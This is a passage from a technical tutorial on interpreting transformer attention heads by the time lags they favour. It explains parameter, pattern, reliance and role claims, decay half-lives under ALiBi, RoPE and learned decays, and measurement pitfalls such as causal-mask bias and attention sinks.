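# Reading attention heads as short-lag and long-lag specialists: how to measure, test and report what a head does with time

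## What an attention head does, and four things "short-lag head" can mean

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models and many models of video, speech and other sequential data. A transformer receives its input as a series of steps, such as tokens of text (words or pieces of words), video frames, or time points in a series of measurements. Attention heads carry information between steps. For each step, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from the series, in most models using only that step and earlier ones. A model contains dozens to thousands of heads, and they differ in which steps they weight. Some put most of their weight one or two steps back, some far back, and some at one particular delay.

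Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, often name heads after such preferences, as in "local head", "memory head" or "previous-token head". These names are convenient, but they can also suggest that the model has a "short-lag monitor" for the recent past and a separate "long-lag monitor" for the distant past. Whether a particular head deserves such a name has to be tested empirically, and a picture of its weights provides only part of the evidence.

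### How a head computes its output

At each step i, the model keeps a running state x_i, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the input at that step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this state the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

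A head multiplies the running state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query, q_i = W_Q x_i, belongs to the current step. The key, k_j = W_K x_j, and the value, v_j = W_V x_j, belong to each step j that the head may draw on. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the key vector. A function named softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention weights a_ij. At any step i these weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

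In a language model, a causal mask sets the score of every later step to minus infinity before the softmax, so those steps get zero weight and step i draws only on itself and earlier steps. The mask is easy to see in a heatmap of the weights, with the current step on the vertical axis and the source step on the horizontal. *TimeFormer* (2025), which presents a time-series forecasting model, shows a heatmap in which every non-zero weight lies in the lower triangle. Some transformers have no such mask. The model in *GazeFlow* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) uses a whole clip at once to predict where the wearer of a head-mounted camera is looking, and some of its heads put most of their weight on later frames.

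With the weights in hand, the head adds up the values in proportion, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the running state at step i. The head's output is therefore

h_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

A layer runs several heads in parallel. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which h heads split the d_model numbers of the running state so that each works in d_model / h dimensions. BERT, a much-studied language model, has 144 heads. The gaze model has 48 heads that link frames, eight in each of six layers. Within a layer, the heads work independently and their outputs add, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution or to remove it.

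A head in a later layer reads a running state that already contains the output of earlier heads, so the information it reads at step j may have come from well before j. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one step back but none that attend two steps back, and they suspect that pairs of one-step heads in successive layers together reach two steps back.

W_Q and W_K enter the formula only through the attention weights. They form the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head "looks", meaning which steps get large weights. W_V and W_O form the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from those steps. Elhage and colleagues illustrate how separable the two circuits are with a thought experiment on a one-layer model that has only attention heads. If you run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen,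 its output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. A head's pattern over time describes only its QK circuit, so you can't infer what the OV circuit does from that pattern alone.

### The previous-token head and the induction head

Two kinds of head are standard examples in this literature. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the previous token and copies information about it to the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, puts its weight on the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

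An induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each step. The induction head's keys carry that record, so a query built from the current token matches the step right after that token's earlier appearance. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat, where knowledge of language doesn't help. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that induction heads are ordinary attention heads that acquire this mechanism in standard training.

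*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) separately analyzes the two halves of such heads in language models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The query-key half selects the matching position, and the value-output half raises the score of the token found there. In one representative head, however, the copied token scored highest in the whole vocabulary for only about one source token in five.

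Real heads also don't fit their names exactly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's clearest previous-token head puts only around 60% of its attention weight one step back, and it also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Several other heads in the same layer also put substantial weight one step back.

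### Lag, time profile, offset and decay

The lag of a source step j is its distance from the current step i, which is i − j in steps and can also be given in clock time. A head's time profile is its average weight at each lag. All cells on a diagonal of a heatmap have the same lag, so averaging along each diagonal gives the profile. Zhao and colleagues made theirs this way. The offset is the lag at which the profile peaks, or at which a bias built into the head peaks. Where weight falls with lag, the decay rate is how fast it falls, and the half-life is the increase in lag over which it halves. If each further step back multiplies the weight by 0.9, the half-life is about 6.6 steps.

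Papers use "offset" and "lag" differently. Bushnaq and colleagues write "offset" for any distance between two steps. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, count "lag" from an earlier occurrence of a repeated word. They give a model 500 random words followed by a repeat of the word at index 250, so lag +1 is the word at index 251, 249 steps behind the current word.

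In a small invented example of the formula, each of five steps has two numbers: a flag, which is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, and a reading. The event occurs at step 2, and two heads compute their output at step 5. For simplicity, their scores depend only on lag. For lags 0 to 4, the exponentiated scores are 4, 12, 2, 1, 1 in head A and 1, 1, 2, 12, 4 in head B. Each set sums to 20, so dividing by 20 gives the weights.

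| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag from step 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Weight in head A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weight in head B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose W_O W_V in both heads copies the flag and drops the reading. Head A then outputs 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and head B outputs 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. If the event moves to step 4, the outputs swap.

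If we change only the value-output half of head A, so that it copies the reading and drops the flag, its attention weights and heatmap stay the same. Its output becomes 0.05×2 + 0.05×2 + 0.10×3 + 0.60×5 + 0.20×4 = 4.3, whether or not an event occurred. Head A now smooths recent readings.

The mask also affects how a head distributes its weight. At step 3 there is no position at lag 3 yet, so head B divides its weight among lags 0, 1 and 2 as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Half the weight of this "long-lag" head is then within one step of the current position. Head A's profile still peaks at lag 1 (0.66) and head B's at lag 3 (0.675) when each lag is averaged over the positions where it exists, so their offsets are 1 and 3.

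### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

Someone who calls head A a "short-lag head" might be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A parameter claim states the value of a head's learned offset or decay. Reading the model's weights is enough to establish it, without any data. But the value alone can give the wrong idea of where the attention weight ends up. In one version of the model in *Robust Filter Attention* (2025), each decaying head concentrates on a single band of lags, and the band moves closer to the current step as the decay rate grows. Decay alone always favours lag 0, and the band sits further back only because a second quantity, precision, rises with lag.

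A standard head has no single decay number. Bushnaq and colleagues used the weight matrices of such heads to compute how strongly pairs of query and key components interact at each lag. They took only the sign of each component's typical activity from data. In several heads, the same pair interacts strongly at short lags and weakly or negatively at long ones.

A pattern claim is that the head places its weight at certain lags on certain data. Supporting it requires running the model on a sample and averaging the head's attention weights. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) did this for 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens, recording measures that included each head's share of weight one step back and within a five-token window. Because a pattern claim is specific to its sample, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies heads on its own task's inputs and does not borrow labels from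 earlier work.

An induction head's lag can depend heavily on the sample. Bajaj and colleagues score induction heads on a list of 1,000 tokens followed by the same list, where the step the head should pick is always 999 steps back. On a repeated list of 20 tokens, it would be 19 steps back. The same mechanism would look long-lag in the first test and fairly short-lag in the second.

Many published labels are based on attention patterns, although their wording often suggests more than a pattern. *Head Forcing* (2026), on video generation, calls heads "local" if they stay near the current frames, "anchor" if they put a stripe of weight on the first frame, and "memory" if their weight spreads over the whole history. Zhao and colleagues sort heads into look-back, look-ahead, split and local "temporal roles" by the shape of their time profiles. The spread alone is weak evidence that a "memory"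 head retrieves anything, because softmax also spreads weight evenly whenever the scores are nearly equal, though "memory" may turn out to be the right word.

A reliance claim is a causal claim that the model's output depends on what the head brings from those lags. Kadem and Zheng treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses and ask for an intervention, typically ablation (removing a head's contribution), before anyone claims a cause. The repeated-word experiment used ablation. Several of the models gave their highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word's first occurrence. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Bajaj and colleagues measured that probability at 0.0042 after removing the top-scoring induction head and at 0.0002 after removing the top 100. Removing 100 random heads raised the probability in every model but one, so general damage is a poor explanation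 of the drop. The result supports the claim that the model relies on these induction heads as a group, but it doesn't show how much any single head matters.

"This head is a short-lag monitor" is a role claim: it means that the head does one describable job, distinct from the jobs of other heads, across the inputs the model receives. The word "monitor" adds the condition that the head's output must differ according to whether a particular event happened within its window. The version of head A that copies readings weights recent steps on every input and fails this condition. The version that copies the flag satisfies it for one kind of event, but the role claim would still need evidence that later layers use the flag, that other heads do not do the same job, and that the behaviour holds up on other inputs.

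*Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* (2018) was an early attempt to tie heads to events. It tested whether certain heads in a speech recogniser respond to certain types of sound, by correlating the attention each frame received with the phoneme spoken there. Heads did correspond to groups of sounds, though the authors grouped the phonemes by hand and left out four that did not fit. One head always favoured the end of the utterance, and another was mostly unfocused. Correlating attention with phonemes is closer to what "monitor" requires than a time profile is, but it still concerns only the attention weights.

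Evidence that a model relies on a head, and that task information can be read from it, may still not establish the head's role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal damaged clock-time arithmetic by 1.875 nats (a unit of log-probability) and other tasks by at most 0.486. A probe, meaning a small predictor trained on the heads' activity, could read task information from them. Restoring the leading head's original activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head selects the operation, Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but a control patch that involved no change of operation raised it by 1.338. The head had carried general context from the prompt. Quirke tested only some combinations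 of model and task and does not conclude that transferable states are absent elsewhere, but the case is a good reason to separate claims about a head's role from claims that the model relies on it.

A role may also belong to more than one head. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes one head that favours the earliest frames of a window and another that favours the latest, and suggests that together they supply the two ends of a comparison over time that neither could make alone. The previous-token head raises a similar difficulty for names based on lag. Its attention weight is at lag 1, but in the induction circuit it lets the induction head match a token that may be hundreds of steps back. Elhage and colleagues observe that anyone who missed this link would completely misunderstand the previous-token head's role.

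## Reading a head's offset and decay from its parameters

Some designs, unlike the standard one, give each head an explicit number for time, which can be a penalty per step, a decay factor or a preferred delay. We can make a parameter claim about such a head with arithmetic alone, but the number is less informative than it seems if the content scores (the query-key products) can easily override it, or if the designer chose it before training.

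### Fixed slopes and half-lives

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to lag:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k − m × (i − j)

Each head has its own slope m, which the designer fixes and training leaves alone. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the penalty multiplies the weight of a step at lag L by e^(−mL), relative to the current step. When content scores are equal, the half-life is therefore ln 2 / m, or 0.693 / m. In a layer of eight heads, each slope is half the one before:

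| Slope m | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in steps | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11 | 22 | 44 | 89 | 177 |
| Penalty at lag 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

In the first head, a step 100 back gets as much weight as the current step only if its content score is 50 higher. The match would have to be e^50 times stronger, so the slope effectively rules that step out. In the last head, an advantage of 0.39 is enough. That head can put most of its weight at lag 100 on one input and at lag 1 on the next, and we can't tell from its slope which it will do.

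In *Dynamical Kernel Attention*, Racioppo (2026) tested how well the slopes alone predict which steps a head can do without, using a small ALiBi language model with six layers of eight heads on passages of 4,096 tokens. In each head, Racioppo dropped every step whose penalty exceeded a threshold. A threshold of ln 100, about 4.6, keeps 9 steps in the first head and 1,179 in the last, or 294 on average. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 22.03 to 22.21. But for one token in a thousand, the loss rose by at least 1.83 nats, which cut the correct token's probability to about a sixth of its earlier value or less. With a threshold of ln 1,000, which keeps 441 steps on average, that figure fell to 0.57 nats. The slopes predict average behaviour well but miss occasional cases, presumably ones where a strong match far back outweighed the penalty.

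Heatmaps can hide these differences. *Robust Filter Attention* plots an ALiBi model's attention maps at 4,096 tokens, and all the heads look tightly local, though some are modestly wider. A half-life of 177 steps covers only about 4% of that axis, so heads whose half-lives differ by a factor of 128 can look similar.

### Decay factors

Linear-attention and retention models drop the softmax, and each head keeps a running memory. At every step the head multiplies the memory by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and adds the new input, so an input from L steps ago carries the factor γ^L. The half-life is ln 2 / (−ln γ), which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Because small differences in γ near 1 change the half-life so much, a paper should report γ to more than two decimals.

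The effect of a decay rate depends on where the model applies it. RetNet, a retention model, has no softmax and multiplies its weights by the decay directly. xPos, a position-encoding method, multiplies the score before the softmax. As Racioppo points out, this moves a distant step's score towards zero but never below that of a neutral step. If a step has a score of 4, it gets e^4, or about 55, times the weight of a step with a score of 0. After one half-life its score is 2 and the ratio is about 7, so the half-life applies to the score and not to the weight. At very long lags the ratio approaches 1, which leaves the distant step with about as much weight as the neutral one.

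Robust Filter Attention applies an exponential decay after the softmax. Distant steps can therefore receive softmax weight and lose nearly all of it before the head sums the values. Such steps become attention sinks, which absorb weight but add little to the output. For each head of such a model, Racioppo measured the lag beyond which the head's weight became negligible, then dropped all steps beyond that lag. Perplexity rose from 23.81 to 41.88. With the distant steps gone, their share of the softmax weight went to nearer steps. A strong decay in this design shows that a distant step's content barely affects the output, but the output can still depend on the step's presence.

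Learned decay factors can also end up close together. In Liu (2026), *SymbolicLight V1*, a language model that uses binary "spikes" as inputs to some of its components, each block has twelve heads with this update:

h(t) = α h(t−1) + (1 − α) z(t)

Here z(t) is the head's new input, and α is a learned number between 0 and 1. The learned values range from about 0.917 to 0.948, which correspond to half-lives of about 8 to 13 tokens. The latest 20 tokens get 82% of the weight at the fast end and 66% at the slow end. Although each block has twelve separate parameters, the half-lives differ by less than a factor of two, whereas ALiBi's fixed slopes span a factor of 128. It would be hard to defend calling one of these heads a short-lag monitor and another a long-lag monitor.

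Liu concludes from the half-lives that the decay path provides no long-range memory, since almost nothing remains after 256 steps. The parameters are enough to support this conclusion for the decay path, because no content score can counteract the decay. The conclusion doesn't extend to the whole block, because each block also runs ordinary attention over the previous 256 tokens and the first four, and a learned gate mixes the two outputs.

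### Fixed-lag bands from rotation

Many current language models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which has no decay. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle equal to its position times a frequency ω. Only the difference between the two angles survives in the dot product, so each pair contributes

A cos(ωL + φ)

to the score at lag L. The query and key determine the size A and the phase φ. The contribution repeats every 2π/ω steps. Frequencies usually run from 1 down to about 1/10,000, which gives periods from about 6 tokens to about 60,000.

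A head's score at each lag is the sum of these waves. The score peaks where several waves are near their maximum together, and because it depends only on lag, the peak appears in the heatmap as a diagonal band. The waves don't shrink as lag grows, so another band appears wherever they line up again. For example, a pair with ω = 0.1 that peaks at lag 5 peaks again near lags 68 and 131. A band at a long lag may therefore reflect a delay that the head learned to use, or it may be a repeat of a peak at a shorter lag. Comparing the spacing of the bands with the periods of the model's frequencies helps to distinguish the two.

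*Robust Filter Attention* shows such diagonal bands running across a 4,096-token context in a RoPE model trained on 512 tokens. The model was failing at that length, with a perplexity of 202 against 28 at its training length, so the map alone is weak evidence about normal operation. But Racioppo found diagonal bands within the training length too. Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies, so it has no per-head time parameter to read. The differences between heads come from their query and key matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to compute interactions at each lag from those matrices.

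### Peaks away from the present

Robust Filter Attention can place a peak away from the current step because it treats each earlier step as a noisy measurement of the present. A head has a decay rate μ and three noise levels: η² for noise in the measurement, σ² for the uncertainty that eventually builds up as a measurement ages, and a floor γ². Before content enters, its response at lag L is proportional to

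e^(−μL) / (α e^(−2μL) + β), where α = η² − σ² and β = γ² + σ²

The numerator falls with lag. If α is positive, the denominator falls too, because measurement noise shrinks as the model carries an old measurement forward. When α is also larger than β, the response rises before it falls, and it peaks at

L* = ln(α/β) / (2μ)

With α = 4 and β = 1, a decay rate of 0.01 puts the peak at lag 69, and a rate of 0.05 puts it at lag 14. A rate of 0.001 puts it at lag 693, which is outside a training window of 512 tokens, so the response only rises within the window. *Robust Filter Attention* warns that such a head favours old steps over recent ones and works poorly on longer inputs.

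The response at L* divided by the response at lag 0 is (α + β) / (2√(αβ)). In the example this ratio is 1.25, so the response of the "69-step head" is only a quarter larger at its peak than at the current step, and a modest difference in content can cancel that advantage. With α/β = 100 the ratio is about 5. Anyone reporting an offset from these parameters should also report this ratio, because the offset gives the peak's location but not its height.

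The paper's case for specialised heads rests on learned parameters and attention maps. The maps show the weights before the final decay, so they overstate how much bands at long lags affect the output. The ablations remove a mechanism from the whole model, so they don't test individual heads. A model with spectral coupling, which ties decay to rotation frequency, had a perplexity of 27.54 at the training length. A version without the noise terms that create the peaks reached 27.69, a small gap when training runs differ by about 0.1. At 4,096 tokens, the perplexities were 37.19 with the noise terms and 62.83 without them. The noise terms therefore seem to matter mainly on inputs longer than those in training, but the comparison doesn't show which head's peak is responsible.

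### Offsets in clock time

When data arrive at irregular intervals, a head's time parameter has to refer to elapsed time. A standard example outside attention is the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event raises the rate of later events by an amount that decays as e^(−βt). An attention head with this decay has a half-life of ln 2 / β in seconds or hours, however many events occur in between.

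Zheng, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MATA-Former & SIICU*, built a model for intensive-care records whose heads have both a preferred delay and a width. For two events t seconds apart, the model computes a logarithmic distance D = ln(t/60 + 1) and adds this bias to the score:

−a |D − p|

The peak p corresponds to a delay of 60(e^p − 1) seconds. The slope a controls how sharply the weight drops on either side of the peak. Because D is logarithmic in the delay t, a head has no fixed half-life. With a = 1, the weight beyond the peak halves each time t + 60 doubles, so a head that peaks at a longer delay also spreads its weight over a wider range of delays.

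Head 0, which peaks near 3 minutes, is an example of what Zheng and colleagues call "Immediate Reflex Monitors", and head 24, which peaks near 2 days, is one of their "Long-term Historians". Whether the two cover different periods depends on their slopes. The paper treats a delay as out of range once the bias cuts its weight below about 0.7% of the peak. With a slope of 1, which is roughly where every head starts, the two ranges overlap heavily, because the three-minute head reaches back about 10 hours and the two-day head covers everything from 18 minutes to 297 days. With the maximum slope of 2.5, they don't overlap, because the first head stops at about 29 minutes and the second begins at about 6.5 hours.

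A small network also adjusts the head's peak and slope for each query, so a head has starting values and a range of actual ones. In the deepest layer the slopes move towards zero, and the peak has no effect once the slope vanishes. The first layer's averaged heatmap also shows vertical stripes, which means that later queries keep attending to the same events, including lab tests and medical history. A head with a constant delay would attend to newer events as time passed. Zheng and colleagues take the stripes as evidence that the network adjusts its peaks to stay on important events. If so, these heads' attention depends more on the event than on the lag.

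The monitor and historian labels rest on parameters and maps, while the paper's ablations change every head at once. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model detects rare risks, was 0.372 for an ordinary transformer, 0.420 for a version with adjustable peaks and fixed slopes, and 0.428 for the full model. Adjustable timing is therefore useful, but these scores don't show that the model relies on a three-minute head or that such a head watches for acute events. Zheng and colleagues explain the small final gain by noting that a later peak also widens the window in clock time, so the two parameters can partly substitute for each other.

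### A bank of scales with a limit on content

In Racioppo's Dynamical Kernel Attention, each layer's eight heads have horizons of about 3,162, 1,000, 316, 100, 32, 10, 3 and 1 tokens. A horizon is 1/μ, the lag L at which e^(−μL) has fallen to 37%. A step's contribution to the output is multiplied by e^(−μL), and its share in the normalisation by e^(−2μL), which is equivalent to an ALiBi slope of 2μ. The slowest head thus has a horizon of 3,162 tokens, a half-life of about 2,190 tokens for contributions and a half-life of about 1,100 tokens for shares. If a paper gives only "the timescale" of such a head, it could mean any of these three figures.

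Unlike ALiBi, this design limits what a content match can do. The match can lower a step's weight below what its lag allows but can't raise it above. Racioppo uses this to prove that dropping all steps at lag T or more changes a head's update by at most

B θ(3 + θ) e^(−μT)

for any input, where B is the largest size a value vector can have and θ depends on the head's learned parameters. This is an unusually strong parameter claim, because it rules out any substantial dependence on distant steps without running the model on data. The window can be very cautious, though. For a head with a horizon of 100 tokens and θ = 2,000, keeping the change below 1% of B takes a window of about 1,980 tokens by this formula. When Racioppo set every head's window from the exact version of the bound, the heads kept 1,382 steps on average and perplexity stayed at 21.43. The loss of one token in a thousand rose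 by 0.004 nats or more, compared with 1.83 for the 294-step ALiBi windows. The ALiBi windows were much smaller, so this is not a comparison at equal cost.

Racioppo also tested the scales by dropping steps at lags of 512 or more from one head number at a time, in all layers at once. At 4,096 tokens, this raised the loss by 0.0049 nats per token for the slowest head and 0.0021 for the next slowest, with essentially no effect for the other six. This supports the reading that only the two slowest heads use distant context, though the benefit is small and most of it came from one layer.

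A variant with half the decay rate shows why the intervention was needed. It failed on long inputs because of the head with the third-longest horizon, 632 tokens. Beyond the training length, that head's rotations reached angles that had never occurred in training, while its decay still let 44% of the signal through at lag 512. Dropping only that head's distant steps lowered perplexity from 29.67 to about 22.8. Dropping the distant steps of the two slowest heads, with horizons of 6,325 and 2,000 tokens, made predictions worse, so ranking the heads by horizon would have identified the wrong one.

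A head with a short horizon isn't necessarily active. The design includes a "null slot", an extra entry in the normalisation that stands for making no change. In the fastest head, the context's share against this slot stayed below 0.12 in every layer, so the head with the clearest preference for the immediate past mostly left the running state unchanged.

### What the designer set and what training changed

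An ordered set of timescales in a trained model is a finding only if the designer didn't build in the order. The designs above differ a good deal in how much of it they build in.

| Design | Set before training | Learned in training | Evidence about separate timescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | All slopes | Content scores | Slopes, maps, dropping distant steps |
| SymbolicLight | Form of the decay | One decay factor per head | Decay factors |
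| Robust Filter Attention, spectrally coupled | Rule that ties decay to frequency | Noise levels | Parameters and maps |
| Dynamical Kernel Attention | Frequencies and decay rates | Noise levels, strength of the null slot | Parameters, maps, dropping distant steps by head number |
| MATA-Former | Spread and order of starting peaks | Adjustments for each query | Parameters and maps |

The spectrally coupled variant of Robust Filter Attention divides the rotation frequencies among the heads in order and sets each head's decay rate to b times its highest frequency. Over one full turn of that frequency, the signal is multiplied by e^(−2πb). With b = 0.05, as in the main version, 73% remains after a turn, and with b = 1, as in Dynamical Kernel Attention, 0.2% remains. The coupling suppresses the repeated bands that RoPE produces. It also guarantees that some heads decay quickly and others slowly,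 so the high-frequency heads are short-range because of the rule.

Training did determine the noise levels, and the paper's test of these is more informative. By default, every decaying head starts with measurement noise above the accumulated uncertainty, which makes α positive, so finding positive values after training would mean little. When the heads started with negative α instead, most switched to positive values during training, and the two with the slowest decay stayed negative. This is reasonable evidence that training favours positive α in the faster-decaying heads, although it comes from a single run.

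In Dynamical Kernel Attention, the learned noise changed a step's reliability weight by at most 10% over any lag, and Racioppo attributes the preference for recent steps mostly to the fixed decay. When Racioppo let the heads learn their decay rates, the three fastest heads, which were free to slow down considerably, settled at 0.4 to 0.9 times the designed rate if they started from that rate. If they started at a tenth of it, they rose only to about 0.2 times. A head designed for a horizon of 10 tokens would thus end at 11 to 25 tokens from the designed rate and at about 50 from the lower one. The model that started at the lower rate was only 0.45% worse in perplexity. Quite different horizons work almost equally well here, so a learned decay rate is weak evidence of the timescale that the task requires.

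The heads labelled short-delay and long-delay in MATA-Former already differed in this way before training. Zheng and colleagues spread the starting peaks evenly over the logarithmic time axis in order of head number. By the formulas in their appendix, head 0 starts at about 39 seconds and head 24 at about 26 hours. The reported peaks of 3 minutes and 2 days show that training, or the particular queries, moved both heads towards longer delays. To test whether the division comes from the data, one could start all heads at the same peak, or shuffle the starting order and check whether heads with the same final peak do the same thing. Variation between repeated training runs is a separate question, and runs that share an initialisation can agree more than the data justify.

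SymbolicLight's half-lives of 8 to 13 tokens could mean that training made the heads' half-lives more similar, or that they started out similar and training barely changed them. The starting values of α would help to distinguish these cases.

### When the decay depends on the input

Many recent recurrent and linear-attention models compute the decay factor afresh at every step from the current input. The factor then acts as a gate, and what remains of step j at step i is the product of all the gates in between:

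g_(j+1) × g_(j+2) × … × g_i

Suppose a head's gate is 0.99 on ordinary tokens and 0.1 at the end of a sentence. After ten ordinary tokens, 90% of an input remains, which implies a half-life of 69 steps. If one of the ten ends a sentence, 9% remains, which implies a half-life of about 3 steps. The parameters are the same in both cases. The head's memory extends back to the last sentence boundary, wherever that was, so an average half-life would describe neither case.

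Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, has a gate of this kind in each head. Its update also overwrites what the memory holds under keys similar to the new one, so information can disappear quickly even while the gate stays near 1. *Robust Filter Attention* outlines an extension of its model in which the decay rate varies with the tokens. The total decay from step j to step i is then e^(−(M_i − M_j)), where M is the running sum of the decay rates, so two pairs of steps at the same lag can have very different totals.

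In heads like these, the parameters determine how the input sets the decay rates, so the head has a half-life only for a given input. A report can give the spread of the accumulated decay at each lag over a stated sample. This is a pattern claim because the spread depends on the inputs in that sample.

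## Measuring where a head looks in time

Most attention heads have no time parameter to read, so claims about their timing must be based on attention weights measured on data. The calculation is simple, but the causal mask, attention sinks and averaging can all make a head appear to prefer certain lags when it doesn't.

### From a heatmap to a time profile

The measurement uses inputs of the kind the claim is about, cut to a common length of n steps, with the attention weights saved at full resolution. Each input should be one continuous document or recording. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, joined 300-token excerpts from different documents and measured how strongly each position affected a trained model's state at the last token. The influence spiked at the joins. Because the joins fell at the same positions in all 200 sequences, averaging kept the spikes, which a reader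 could easily mistake for preferred lags.

Next, average the weights along each diagonal. For lag L, the profile on one input is

p(L) = (1/n) Σ a_(i, i−L), summed over i from L + 1 to n

Averaging this over inputs gives the head's time profile. Dividing by n at every lag makes the profile sum to 1, so p(L) is the share of the head's total weight at lag L. Dividing by n − L instead gives the average over the positions where the lag exists. A paper should state which version it uses, because the two differ a lot at long lags.

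The mean also needs a measure of spread, because an average of 0.1 at lag 5 can come from a head that puts a tenth of its weight there at every step or from one that puts all its weight there at one step in ten. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies heads by their average weight at a single lag, with a threshold of 0.1, so it would treat these two heads alike. *WavePrune* (2026) has a stricter definition, requiring a weight of at least 1 − ε at the lag on at least a fraction 1 − η of the steps. With both tolerances at 0.1, neither head qualifies. Reporting the average together with the share of steps where the weight exceeds, say, 0.5 would distinguish the two heads. Error bars should be based on resampling whole inputs, because neighbouring steps in one text are not independent.

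An offset is worth reporting only if the profile has one clear peak that recurs across inputs. A decay constant τ can be estimated by plotting the logarithm of the profile against lag, where an exponential decay e^(−L/τ) appears as a straight line. The half-life is 0.69τ. If only part of the plot is straight, the fit should cover only that part, and the range should be stated. A curve-fitting routine will also return a τ for a flat or double-peaked profile, but that τ won't describe the head.

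### The causal edge

Suppose a head has no preference and spreads its weight evenly over every step it can see, in a window of 256 steps. At step i it sees i steps and gives each a weight of 1/i. Lag L exists only from step L + 1 onwards, so

p(L) = (1/256) × (1/(L+1) + 1/(L+2) + … + 1/256) = (H_256 − H_L) / 256

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number and H_0 = 0. H_256 is 6.124 and H_128 is 5.433, so the profile is 0.0239 at lag 0 and 0.0027 at lag 128. The head seems to weight the current step about nine times as heavily as a step 128 back. The profile also halves by about lag 11, so anyone who fitted a half-life would report a short-lag head.

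The early steps cause this in two ways. They have no distant past, so they add nothing to the long lags. They also have few steps to share their weight among, so they add a lot to the short ones. Averaging only over positions where the lag exists removes the first effect and leaves the second:

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 11 | 64 | 128 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 256 steps | 0.0239 | 0.0200 | 0.0121 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
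| Average over steps where the lag exists | 0.0239 | 0.0201 | 0.0127 | 0.0072 | 0.0054 | 0.0044 |
| Average over steps 129 to 256 only | 0.0054 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 | – |

One correction is to divide the head's profile by (H_256 − H_L)/256 at each lag. The head that spreads its weight evenly then scores 1 at every lag, and a head with 60% of its weight one step back scores about 30 at lag 1. The ratio becomes unreliable at the longest lags, since only six steps per input can look back 250 steps. The other correction, shown in the last row, is to use only the later half of the steps and stop at lag 128, so that every lag draws on the same steps. This discards half the data, but the result is easier to interpret.

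The even-spreading head is a realistic baseline because untrained heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Chowdhury explains that queries and keys have an expected dot product of about zero before training, so the softmax gives each of the i visible steps a weight of about 1/i. Rotary position embedding doesn't change this, since rotating a random vector leaves it equally random. An untrained copy of the model can therefore serve as the baseline when the mask or the input format makes the formula hard to apply.

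Averaging by lag makes a head that spreads its attention evenly seem to favour the recent past, but averaging by position makes it seem to favour the start of the sequence. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives a harmonic formula for the average weight each position receives from such a head when it can't attend to its own step. With 256 steps, the first position gets 0.028 and the 129th gets 0.0027.

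### Attention sinks

Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever it contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a broad practical guide, puts the share at 20–50% in some cases. This attention sink appears as a vertical stripe in a heatmap. In a time profile, it looks like long-range attention because the first token's lag grows with every step.

If a head puts 0.6 of its weight one step back and 0.4 on the first token (the sink), its mean lag at step 256 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 255, or about 103 steps, although it puts no weight on the token 103 steps back. In the profile, the sink adds 0.4/256 = 0.0016 at every lag, which is barely visible. Dividing by the even-spreading baseline to correct for the causal edge changes the sink's contribution to 0.07 at lag 0, 0.58 at lag 128 and 102 at lag 255, which falsely suggests a strong preference for the distant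 past.

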